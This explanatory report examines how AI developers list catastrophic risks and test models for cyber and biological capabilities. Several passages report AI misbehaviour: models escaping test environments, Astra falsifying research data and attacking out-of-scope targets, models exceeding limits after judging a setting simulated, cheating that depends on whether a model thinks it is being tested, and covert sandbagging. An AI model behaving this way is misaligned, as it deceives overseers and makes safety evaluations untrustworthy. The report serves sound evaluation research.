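The events of 2026 showed the weakness of this arrangement. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Other companies share the problem, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) mentions models from other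 leading developers that escaped their test environments. OpenAI's 2025 research list included roughly the right dangers, but some became practical problems before the company had thresholds for them.

### The lists that laws draw

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a longer list because the company wrote it to meet legal requirements. OpenAI gives two examples in the introduction. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), the document serves as the company's published safety framework. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, it is the public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework. OpenAI does not name New York's RAISE Act alongside them.

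The document covers the four systemic risks in the EU's Code:

- Cyber offence means enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems.
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks include accidents as well as attacks.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through influence operations or election interference.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

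California's law refers to "catastrophic" risks, and OpenAI uses "systemic" for both the Californian and European categories. The document's lower bar for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, comes from the California law. Part of OpenAI's description of loss of control also comes from that law. The description includes a model acting on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

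These legal definitions include events that OpenAI's own framework would leave out. Suppose someone uses a model to spread false rumours, and the resulting riot kills sixty people. That death toll is above the legal threshold but far below the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. Election interference is on the legal list even if nobody dies.

OpenAI could have merged the two documents, but it would have had to reconcile different definitions of catastrophic risk. The legal rules also apply to models above certain levels of computing power, while the Preparedness Framework does not depend on those levels. Keeping the documents separate lets OpenAI change its own framework as its practices develop, including where they go further than the law. The drawback is that the same danger can have a different status in each:

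| Danger | OpenAI's first framework (2023) | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Covered, with three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research list | Covered, but the tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Covered, with three tiers |
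| Self-improvement | Tracked under model autonomy | Tracked | Covered under loss of control |
| Autonomous replication | Tracked under model autonomy | Research list | No separate entry, but loss of control covers similar abilities |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Left out | Covered, but without tiers |

The longer legal list includes nuclear weapons and manipulation again, but neither has a level at which OpenAI must conclude that a model has become more dangerous. For manipulation, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, because their effect depends on how many accounts an operator runs and who reads the posts. A laboratory test can't measure either, but monitoring begins only once people have access to the model.

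### Is the list too narrow?

Coggins and colleagues argue that OpenAI's list covers only a small minority of the risks from AI. They compared OpenAI's 2025 framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. By their count, OpenAI asks for some evaluation in three categories and for research in another three. It is free to run evaluations in the other 18 but does not ask for any. They also argue that the framework does not bind the company's leadership.

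The number of categories is weak evidence that OpenAI's list is too narrow. The repository covers AI risks in general, including toxic content, environmental harm and AI systems that work less well for some groups of people. Few of these could kill thousands of people, the kind of harm the framework is meant to prevent. OpenAI also deals with many of them elsewhere. Coggins and colleagues note that it tested two of its models for bias, hallucinations and deception outside the framework.

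Their more specific examples are harder to dismiss. OpenAI tracks chemical and biological weapons but not high-yield explosives or lethal autonomous weapons, although the repository puts all four in the same category. The 18 categories also include the concentration of power and the risks from many AI systems interacting, either of which might do enormous damage without any single identifiable incident.

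Coggins and colleagues also object to the criteria themselves, arguing that a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new, or instantaneous or irremediable. They are right, and the objection to measurability is the most serious. A company that tracks only what it can test will tend to favour dangers that are easy to test. Hacking suits automated tests because a program can check whether an attack worked. Such tests don't suit the gradual loss of human influence over important decisions, and nobody knows what score should cause alarm.

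A threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. A company could list concentration of power as a tracked danger, have no convincing test for it, and still report at every release that it had found no cause for concern. That might be worse than leaving the danger off the list, because the reports would look like evidence of safety.

Companies would do less damage if they used measurability to decide how to respond to a danger rather than whether to list it. OpenAI already does something like this in its legal framework, which lists manipulation and relies on monitoring. It could list nuclear weapons too, and ask cleared government experts to run the tests and report only whether a model was dangerous. This would not be a large step, because OpenAI already plans to consult the US government about nuclear safeguards.

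A short main list is practical because each tracked danger needs specialists, its own tests and its own safeguards. OpenAI also now releases models so often that it relies heavily on automated tests. With 24 categories, the company would probably test most of them superficially. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "go deep" in a small set of categories. It admitted that the set was almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns".

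OpenAI also had a more ambitious argument for a short list. It chose the 2023 categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" needed for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. A company using this approach has to foresee the abilities a model would need to cause a disaster, but not every possible disaster. To bring down a power grid, for instance, a model would probably have to hack the control systems or persuade an operator to let it in, and tests for hacking and persuasion would give warning of both.

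This argument works only if the set is complete, because removing one tripwire leaves open every route to catastrophe that depends on that capability. OpenAI has since stopped tracking persuasion and autonomous replication, which it included in the minimal set in 2023, so either they were never necessary or the current list has a gap. OpenAI says the threat models for replication need more work, but that does not show that replication was unnecessary to the set. For persuasion, OpenAI would have to show that no catastrophe depends on a model's ability to influence people, which its stated reasons do not address.

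## How do testers find out what a model can really do?

An ordinary conversation is a poor guide to how close a model is to a danger threshold, because the model may refuse to answer, stop early or lack a tool it needs. Testers therefore put a lot of work into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. OpenAI aims to approximate the full capability that the attacker in its threat model could draw out.

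### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model can fail a test about pathogens by declining to answer, so OpenAI tests a "helpful-only" version that almost never refuses.

When testers use the ordinary version, they have to decide how to count its refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a 60-question biology test on which Astra scored 63%, or 38 correct answers. OpenAI also gives a score of 90%, which counts every refusal and deliberately incomplete answer as correct. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, leaves refused questions out of its calculations. That method would remove 16 questions from OpenAI's test and give a score of about 86% (38 out of 44). OpenAI had set its warning level at 80%, which is above the raw score but below both adjusted scores.

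The helpful-only version is sometimes weaker than the ordinary model, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also changes other abilities. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary model scored 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher score.

Testers also give the model scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it run code, search the web, keep notes or pass parts of a job to copies of itself. With scaffolding, a model can look for flaws in a program and try again when something breaks, rather than just explain how to look. In OpenAI's long cybersecurity trials, Astra had web access, debugging tools and up to 64 of these copies. The experts who supervised the trials could intervene for safety but could not offer ideas, because the results would then have reflected their ability as well as the model's. The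 length of a trial can also change its result. In one of these trials Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so a team that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

Testers can also let the model attempt the same task several times and count it as solved if any attempt works. Whether this is realistic depends on the attacker. A hacker can usually see at once whether an attack has worked and discard the failures. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may spend weeks on each attempt, and may be unable to tell which of ten different answers is right. For that person, the model's success rate on a single attempt is more relevant.

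Further training matters most when a developer plans to release a model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals or teach it specialist material, and the developer cannot take the weights back. OpenAI therefore says its testers should fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower set of examples) if its weights will be released. Releasing the weights of an existing model, or letting customers fine-tune it, can also require a new assessment. If a company keeps the weights private and its testers skip fine-tuning, the test result depends on nobody stealing the weights.

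### Automated tests and deep dives

The imaginary model Heron went through a batch of automated exercises and then a slower study by specialists. OpenAI formally divides its tests the same way. Every model its framework covers takes the automated tests before release. The slower studies, which OpenAI calls deep dives, can include attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies with human participants, and assessments by outside organisations.

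When human experts can take the same automated test as a model, OpenAI often uses their results to set its indicative threshold, a preset warning score. For a set of virology questions, it used the estimated 80th percentile among 36 virologists, which was only 31%. A model that scores higher than that does better than about four in five of the specialists. For tests without expert results, such as the one on protein mutations, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts and chose provisional thresholds after internal discussion. It acknowledged that setting them was difficult.

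OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision, meaning that few alarms are false, and high recall, meaning that few dangerous models go undetected. Moving the preset score usually improves one and worsens the other. Lowering it catches more dangerous models but also sends more harmless ones to a resource-intensive deep dive.

A missed danger is usually worse than a false alarm, which takes up some weeks of expert time. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If that conclusion is wrong, the deep dive that might have revealed the mistake never happens. OpenAI partly guards against this by running periodic deep dives to check the automated tests.

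### Why ruling a capability out is harder than ruling it in

OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound partly because others may later find better methods. Even with the best methods, testers may miss an ability by chance.

Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of independent attempts. Its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so its chance of succeeding at least once is about 65%. A tester who tried the task once would probably see a failure and might conclude that the model could not do it, even though an attacker who tried ten times would probably succeed.

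Now suppose testers run the task 30 times and the model never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the testers can only say that the true rate is below roughly 10%. A useful rule of thumb is that zero successes in *n* trials still allow a true rate of about 3/*n*. The table shows what this means for an attacker who can keep trying:

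| Trials, all failures | Highest true success rate still allowed at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts at that rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

One verified success is enough to show that a model can do a task, even if it failed many times before. Ruling out a capability takes hundreds or thousands of trials, which is practical for short questions but not for long projects. Three hundred trials of 29 hours each would take almost a year if testers ran them one after another.

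The calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often wrong. A model that lacks a crucial idea will fail every time. An average of 10% across 100 tasks could mean that the model always solves ten of them and never solves the others, in which case more attempts would not raise the score. Testers can check for this by repeating each task. For one set of cybersecurity tasks, OpenAI measured success both on a single attempt and across four attempts.

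Testers also learn nothing from more trials about situations that the test leaves out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and looked for falsified data. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Apollo found none in 20,000 runs, which puts the true rate below about 0.015%. Without that explanation, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, at least ten times the rate with it.

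Heron's exercises were easier than the real task. A low score on such exercises can be good evidence of safety, but only if the testers gave the model enough attempts.

### Contaminated and saturated tests

A test is contaminated if the model's training data included the questions or answers. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in a web browser, but OpenAI believes contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled another published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Keeping questions private also helps. For one biology test, OpenAI had scientists write up procedures from their own laboratories that were not available online.

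A test can also give away its answers. In another biology test, Astra had to find the working protein among five candidates without being told how many worked. The name of a software setting contained "single_true", and some intermediate versions of the model inferred from it that only one protein worked. This was one reason OpenAI decided to retire the test.

Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so a company that accepts the score will err on the side of caution. But once the company knows that a test is contaminated, it can easily dismiss a high score that reflects real ability.

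A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that it no longer distinguishes a strong model from a stronger one. For this reason, OpenAI has retired both automated tests it used for its High threshold in cybersecurity. Once a test is saturated, a company can no longer use it to make the simplest argument for safety, which is that a model cannot do even the easy version of a dangerous task. The company needs a harder test or a different kind of evidence.

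Anthropic's clearest evaluations also no longer register gains in capability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. When Anthropic assessed how well Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, most of its tests of autonomous work were already saturated. It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Employees may notice strengths and weaknesses that a benchmark misses, but 16 is a small sample and they have an interest in the answer.

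### Weak elicitation

Testers can also underestimate a model because they didn't try hard enough to draw out its abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. One was best-of-N, in which the model produces several answers and testers use the best. Another was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. Anthropic thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models, and it began to track such gaps systematically. But ordinary users could have tried either technique, so the tests may have missed abilities that people could find without special skill.

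Time pressure makes this kind of failure more likely. In the same review, Anthropic said it had finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were refining their elicitation. To avoid rushed work, it then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Better tests are a good reason for a longer interval, but the change also gave models twice as long to improve between assessments.

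### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers often measure it by counting how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during a training run, so it can grow during a model's training as well as from one model to the next.

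Most 2026 measurements are higher than the 2025 figures, but they come from different tests and do not form a single trend. Apollo directly compared two models in results published in OpenAI's system card. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 expressed awareness of being tested in 27.7% of samples and Astra in 41.1%. At maximum effort, Astra reached 50.6%. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found more signs of awareness in the later GPT-6.2 Astra. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect when they are being evaluated.

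More realistic tests seem to reduce models' awareness of being tested without eliminating it. OpenAI had Astra continue about 54,000 past coding tasks from inside the company, with another model simulating the tools. Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of cases, far less than in Apollo's tests. The rate in the original work, which came from several models, was 0.76%.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Yet they respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This differs from the usual worry, which is that a model will behave well only when it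 notices a test.

This may be because the models often misjudged the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test to real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample. Still, the study suggests that it is hard to correct a score for awareness, because awareness can either raise or lower it.

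A more direct way to measure the effect is to tell the model about the test and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes adding one line to a prompt to say that the task was part of a benchmark. With that line, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single artificial environment.

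Anthropic has measured how common evaluation awareness is in Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards. It examined the model's internal workings, so it could detect awareness that didn't appear in the written reasoning. In 43% of audit transcripts, it found signs that awareness had shaped a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how much to discount the audit's results.

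A model may also misbehave because it thinks its environment is simulated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra attacked outside targets in some simulated hacking exercises. Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced its behavior. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as simulated, the result is much less worrying. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then exceeded their permitted limits.

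All these studies are about how models behave. Awareness of being tested is less of a problem for tests of capability, because it distorts the score only if the model holds back. A model that recognises a hacking exercise may still do its best, as a student does in an exam.

### Sandbagging

Holding back in this way, or sandbagging, is hard to detect because a failure looks much the same whether or not the model could have done the task. Monitoring programs can look for clues in the model's written reasoning, but this works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

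OpenAI tested its monitoring by telling Astra to underperform deliberately, or "sandbag", and to hide that it was doing so. Astra hid it far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can sandbag but is not evidence that it does so on its own initiative.

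An unexpected fall in scores can be a warning sign, but an ambiguous one. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than earlier models on some biology tests, and Mowshowitz worried that evaluation awareness and sandbagging might be involved. Stricter refusals could also have lowered the scores, and OpenAI had adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests.

OpenAI's fallback is to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability, but its framework includes no method for choosing that limit when the test scores are in doubt. One option is to assume that a new model can do at least what its predecessors could, but this does not show how much more it can do.

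### Who runs the tests and what outsiders can see

Developers run most of the tests themselves, often using questions that specialist organisations have written. Some also let outsiders test a model before its release. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes several such evaluations, including work by these four organisations:

| Tester | Subject | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, with safety classifiers off for capability tests; also two versions with safeguards |
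| Irregular, a security company | Hacking | Three sets of tests in closed environments without public internet access |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days with a near-final version, including two with its reasoning visible |
| UK AI Security Institute | Sabotage, out-of-scope attacks and abilities that could help a model evade monitoring | Limited time; could not complete its tests of how well monitoring works when the model acts through tools |

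The limits in the last column affect what the testers can conclude. Apollo could not compare Astra's awareness with that of GPT-5.6 Sol because it had never had access to Sol's reasoning. Apollo also had only three days to test Astra, while an attacker can spend months on a model. It said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given the short testing period and the model's high awareness.

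The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, worked with OpenAI in 2025 alongside the UK institute. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers had access to non-public tools and design details, which let them attack OpenAI's safeguards more thoroughly than public information would have.

Outside testers sometimes test a different version from the one customers receive. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model. This made the test more cautious, but a weaker early version would have made the released model look safer than it was.

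Companies also keep much control over whether outside testing happens. OpenAI commits to independent capability tests only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and the tests are "available and feasible". Anthropic brought in METR to review part of its February 2026 Risk Report, and METR (2026) published an updated assessment in which it anticipated changes to the public version.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report. It had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the trust has the power to approve them.

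## How is a model tested for help with biological and chemical weapons?

To carry out a biological attack, someone has to choose an agent, obtain it, produce enough of it and spread it. Developers can't test a model's help with a real attack, so they test the steps separately, on paper, on a computer or with harmless stand-ins. They then judge whether the combined results amount to the kind of help described in their thresholds. Randomised trials, in which people attempt laboratory work with or without a model, measure uplift more directly, but they are slow and rare.

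### Questions and troubleshooting

The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known answers. OpenAI developed its biorisk knowledge test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to check whether a model knows what someone planning an attack would need to know. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports the scores of GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists that OpenAI released in October to organisations it approves. Rosalind has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, but it refused only 9.4% of the questions, while Astra refused 29.2%. When each model was scored on its most frequent answer over 32 attempts, Rosalind got 78.3% right and Astra 63.3%. Astra's ordinary score therefore understated its knowledge by about 15 points because of refusals. OpenAI compares the result with its warning score of 80% rather than with a human baseline, and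 Rosalind exceeds that score only when refusals count as correct, which gives it 85.0%.

A novice probably lacks troubleshooting experience more than facts. Laboratory work often fails for reasons that textbooks leave out, and a beginner without a supervisor may not know what went wrong. The non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can help with such problems. It is one of the three public benchmarks that developers use most, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own experiments. Review, editing and trials with non-experts reduced these to 322, of which 221 include an image. The questions are meant to be impossible to answer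 by searching the internet.

*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. The low average partly reflects strict scoring. In the multi-select version, a respondent has to mark every correct statement and no incorrect ones, so someone guessing at a question with five statements would be right about once in 32 tries. A virologist who gets one statement wrong receives no credit for the other four, whereas in a laboratory she could ask a colleague or repeat the experiment.

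Models passed this baseline early. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025), Justen tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the best score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the VCT and beat 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), and Claude Opus 5.5 also scored near the top. GPT-6.2 Astra did equally well on a revised version of the test that makes shortcuts harder, which is some evidence that it was not exploiting the format.

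The latest improvement is too small to mean much. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT but lower on two of SecureBio's other knowledge tests. Test conditions can affect scores almost as much as the choice of model. In October, OpenAI corrected one of GPT-6 Astra's results from 61.6% to 59.2% because the model had used web search and the comparison models had not. The comparison with experts is more informative, because a developer can no longer argue that its model knows too little virology to be useful.

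### Long answers

A person following a laboratory procedure needs all of it to work, so testers also set longer written tasks in which a model has to plan or explain a whole piece of work. Graders mark the answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 includes long-form virology tasks of this kind. They represent the part of the threat model between having an idea and having a working product. The specialists who write the rubric usually set the human standard, so there may be no score from people who attempted the same task.

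It can be hard to tell from a rubric score whether someone following the model's answer would succeed. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently. It would earn 95% of the marks on average, but only about 36% of its answers would be free of errors. Those errors would matter less to a trained biologist, who would spot many of them, than to a novice, who might follow every one. A rubric can allow for this by giving no credit to an answer with a mistake that would make the procedure fail, but someone still has to decide which mistakes those are.

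OpenAI uses shorter open-ended questions for similar reasons. In ProtocolQA, a model reads a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong and has to explain how to fix it, without a list of possible answers. In early 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex scored about 44% on this test, below an expert baseline of 54%. Models can therefore be far ahead of experts on one troubleshooting test and behind them on another, and a developer that ran only the first would overestimate its model's progress.

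### Agent tasks

Agent tasks measure what a model can do with software over many steps without a person directing each one. SecureBio's ReproBAIT gives an agent scientific papers about a specialised biological AI tool and has it rebuild the tool. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards removed, achieved between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task, of the published tool's performance, which serves as the human baseline. The test represents the design step of weapon development, where a group without computational biologists might otherwise be stuck.

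Another SecureBio test measures whether an agent can get past the screening software that companies making DNA to order use to catch dangerous requests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% without safeguards, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. It's hard to know how worrying these scores are without a result from skilled people for comparison, and getting past the software is only one of the obstacles to an attack.

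This test also exposed a fault in the model's safeguards. With OpenAI's classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests. The model should refuse even without the classifiers, and earlier models had refused every request. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused them all. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a separate set of 542 prompts that SecureBio uses to measure refusals more broadly. Some of these prompts are harmless, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything.

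A third kind of agent task comes closer to laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a simulation by Sequitur Research. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It designed the experiments, operated simulated instruments and had to recover from its own mistakes, with no further guidance once a run began. The task represents the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold in which a model completes the whole cycle without human intervention. OpenAI has not yet decided what result should cause concern. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so a success would be weaker evidence that the model could help someone working in a garage.

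### Specialists as testers

A fixed test covers only what its designers thought to include. In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and follow up whatever looks promising. SecureBio's virologists did this with GPT-6.2 Astra to assess both what information it could provide and how readily it answered high-risk questions. The specialists compare the model's help with what they know they could have found or worked out without it. Red-teaming is more flexible than a fixed test, but the result is a judgement and may vary with the people who make it.

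OpenAI also tried a new exercise on the first step of the threat model, choosing a weapon. It asked two leading experts in pandemic science to elicit sensitive ideas about existing and novel threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. The experts kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate an attacker who lacks specialised knowledge and is looking for an idea. They concluded that the model was weak at producing such ideas and struggled to combine known concepts creatively. This result is reassuring about that kind of attacker, but it is much weaker evidence about a specialist who already has a partial idea and knows which questions to ask.

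### Why chemistry gets fewer tests

Most of this testing is biological, even though the thresholds also cover chemical weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", all of them about biology. OpenAI uses the biological tests as indicators for both kinds of threat because biological threats could be more severe. Anthropic's threat models for Claude Opus 4 also focused on biological risks.

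The 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway gives this ranking some support. It killed fewer than 20 people, although the religious group behind it had considerable money and trained chemists. Written tests may also be less useful for chemical weapons, because much of the difficulty is probably in getting controlled materials and handling them safely.

Still, the biological tests could miss an improvement in chemistry. Rosalind scored 49.6% on a test of medicinal chemistry, up from 28.9% for the previous version. OpenAI ran that test to measure how useful the model was for developing drugs. The eight weapons tests would not show whether a similar improvement had made the model more useful to someone planning a chemical attack. A small set of chemical tests would check this with little effort.

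### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Before 2025, developers could usually argue that their models failed too many of these tests to be dangerous. Anthropic could no longer argue this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had run trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire weapons, along with expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, knowledge questions and several tests of laboratory and computational biology. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave novices dangerous help, though it did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous. It released the model under ASL-3, a set of stronger protections that includes classifiers and tighter security for the weights.

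OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use a computer. It had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution treated it as High. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold below the company's Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

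The three companies were reacting to the same problem. Their models did well on tests of knowledge and troubleshooting, but these tests do not measure the remaining obstacles that might stop a novice, such as a lack of manual skill. When tests cannot settle whether safeguards are needed, the possibility that leaving them out could contribute to an epidemic has to be weighed against the expense of unnecessary safeguards and the annoyance to some biologists. That is a strong argument for precaution at the lower threshold, where the safeguards already existed and the companies could still release their models. The argument is harder to apply at a higher threshold if crossing it means stopping development.

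By 2026, Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment. The model gave specific, usable information and saved even experts substantial time. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though the company was uncertain about this.

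### Why help with novel weapons is harder to test

Specialists can write questions about a known weapon and agree on the answers, but there are no established answers for a novel one. The only conclusive way to find out whether a model's design worked would be to make it, which would create the danger the test is meant to prevent. Testers therefore use harmless problems that seem to need the same abilities, and they have to argue that the problems are similar enough.

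Two of OpenAI's newer tests measure research judgement and originality, which a designer of new weapons would need. In Bio-Probe, a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026, so the model cannot have read them. In EUREKA-Bench, a model invents a method for a prediction problem in computational biology. OpenAI measures the method's accuracy on data the model has not seen and grades its novelty separately. But 21 results are too few to distinguish skill from luck with much confidence, and a model could be original about enzymes without being able to design a pathogen.

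Experts are also harder to use as a baseline. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety used 36 virologists as the baseline for the VCT, but there may be only a few hundred people in the world with the expertise that CB-2 describes. The improvement to detect is also smaller, because experts already succeed at much of the work. If a model raised novices' success rate from 5% to 30%, a study with about 30 people in each group would detect the change 80% of the time. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% among experts as reliably would take about 350 people in each group, and there may not be that many specialists.

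A high score is also ambiguous, because scientists use the same abilities to develop medicines. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug developed from toxic components of snake venom. Sophisticated attackers can exploit this overlap to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models can design new proteins without specialised biology software. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of attaching to five targets, although specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. This is progress on design and could benefit patients, but it does not show whether the model could replace a weapons specialist, whose work goes well beyond design.

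Finally, testers cannot publish much of the best evidence. OpenAI kept its two pandemic experts' findings secret because they could draw attention to harmful ideas. This is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with only a one-paragraph conclusion. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. CB-2 therefore has no agreed score that would force the company to change its judgment.

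### The judgements of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In the system card *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Mythos 5, the company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Those two conclusions are compatible because Anthropic's revised wording of CB-2 requires a model to substitute for a scarce specialist. Suppose a team that already has such a specialist needs three years to develop a weapon. If Mythos 5 cut that to eighteen months, it would help the team significantly, but a similar team without a specialist would still fail even with the model's help.

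If several capable teams already had specialists, a model that halved their development time could raise the risk a great deal without replacing anyone. The case for Anthropic's threshold is that such teams are very rare, so the big increase in danger would come when many other teams no longer needed a specialist. Which effect matters more depends on how many teams of each kind there are. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which suggests that some teams with their own specialists already exist.

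Anthropic based later decisions partly on this one. In July, it also placed Claude Opus 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2, and judged that the model's chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5. It classified Opus 5.5 the same way in September. Comparing a model with its predecessor is quick and often reasonable, but any mistake about Mythos 5 would carry over to the models compared with it. The company's August Risk Report rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones, according to a summary on the investment platform Webull.

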